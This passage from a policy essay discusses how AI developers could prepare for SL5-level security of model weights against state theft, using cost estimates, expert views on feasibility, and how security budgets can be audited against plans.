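Because of these delays, preparation can be worth paying for even if SL5 turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer will soon have a model that needs SL5. Until the developer reaches SL5, the chance of theft is 20 per cent a year, and a theft would do $50 billion of harm. If the developer starts work only when the need arises, reaching SL5 takes two years, during which the chance of theft is 36 per cent. If it has prepared, reaching SL5 takes six months, and the chance of theft is about 11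 per cent. Assuming SL5 then removes the risk, preparation prevents about $3.8 billion of expected harm and is worth doing if it costs less than that. However, a developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm would pay no more than $380 million.

An annual spending ratio is badly suited to this kind of decision because it would give the developer the most money after its model had become a commercial success, which is too late to order the chips and design the building.

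### Whether developers can and should do it

Nevo, who worked on RAND's original security levels, argues that the US government should lead a two-to-three-year national sprint. Research agencies would pay for safer software and chips, and government bodies would help developers screen staff. Small pilot data centres would come first, then full-scale ones that the government owns and private partners help to run. Every three months, intelligence agencies would test the most important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use. Nevo wants the country to have these tools ready without necessarily using them all at once, so that preparing would not itself slow AI research.

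Stein-Perlman agrees with the goal but doubts that companies are pursuing it. He wrote in 2025 that their published plans reached only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful systems. He worries most about AI that makes a developer's staff as productive as if they worked ten times faster. If a rival could steal such a model immediately, the developer would have no time to make it safe. He doesn't think any company will adopt SL5 on its own, because it would fall behind, so he asks developers to say publicly what security they would choose if their competitors had to match it.

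Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations have since gone some way towards this, though they name SL4. The company has also begun two research projects on what it calls unprecedented levels of security, and set deadlines for them in September 2026. These projects are a long way from a finished building, but a developer would need to start with this kind of work.

Others think that security against states would slow research so much that it would be self-defeating. Brundage doesn't share this view but describes it fairly. AI researchers make progress by talking to one another and trying things quickly, and many of the best in America are not citizens and couldn't easily get a security clearance. If strict rules halved a company's pace or drove its researchers to a competitor, the company would lose the lead that the rules were meant to protect. Thiergart has similar doubts about copying government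 methods. She considers official clearances too slow for the industry and the usual strict separation of teams too burdensome, and she doubts that engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

But Brundage gives the halved pace as an example of an intolerable case, and he says that most single measures have a much smaller effect. Anthropic delayed training by a month to improve its protection against theft, which also suggests that a leading developer can accept some loss of speed.

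Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the most important models very strictly and leaving most algorithmic insights with ordinary protection. Hardly anyone needs access to the weights, since researchers and customers can use a model without handling the file. He compares the weights to the secret keys that secure internet traffic, which billions of people rely on every day but almost nobody can access. He also expects the cost to fall if governments and companies share the work of developing secure chips and software.

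There are two main objections to protecting weights alone. The first is that a rival could train its own model on the protected model's answers, a method known as distillation. Brundage replies that such copies have so far been weaker than the best originals, and some thieves will still want the original weights. The second objection is harder to answer: some insights may be worth more than any single set of weights. Brundage argues that insights are useful only to someone with the hardware to exploit them, but that doesn't reduce the danger from a state with plenty of chips.

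Even so, his plan is a sensible place to start. It slows research less than full secrecy would, and it fits RAND's view that a secure centre for running models is already possible. Developers could test the effect on their work in one such centre before deciding whether to apply stricter rules to whole research teams. The chips and buildings take years, so waiting for complete agreement about SL5 before starting on them would waste time.

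### What a spending figure can still reveal

Budgets are still useful in a requirement-first approach. Some protections have a minimum cost, so a very small budget can reveal neglect. The draft SL5 standard, for example, requires two fully vetted people to be present in a protected area. Covering every shift in an area that is in use around the clock takes about ten employees, so six such areas take about 60. At $350,000 per employee, that costs about $21 million a year. A developer with a total security budget of $7 million can't be staffing six areas this way, even if its policy says it does. But a budget of $700 million wouldn't prove that the areas were staffed.

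Spending figures are also useful for tracking one developer over time, as long as they cover the same things each year. If a company cut its security spending by 40 per cent while opening new data centres, a regulator or board member would know to ask why. There may be a good reason, such as the completion of an expensive building. Anthropic said in 2024 that about 8 per cent of its staff worked in security-related jobs, and this figure would be more informative if the company repeated the count every year with the same definition.

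A budget is most useful when checked against a plan. Suppose a developer promises to reach a certain level of security in three years, and its engineers put the cost at $900 million. They need $600 million in the first year, to order chips and begin construction, and $150 million in each of the next two. The board approves $300 million a year. The totals match, but the first year is $300 million short, so the chips and the building will be late. An auditor could discover the shortfall by comparing the two schedules, without learning any secrets about how the defences work.
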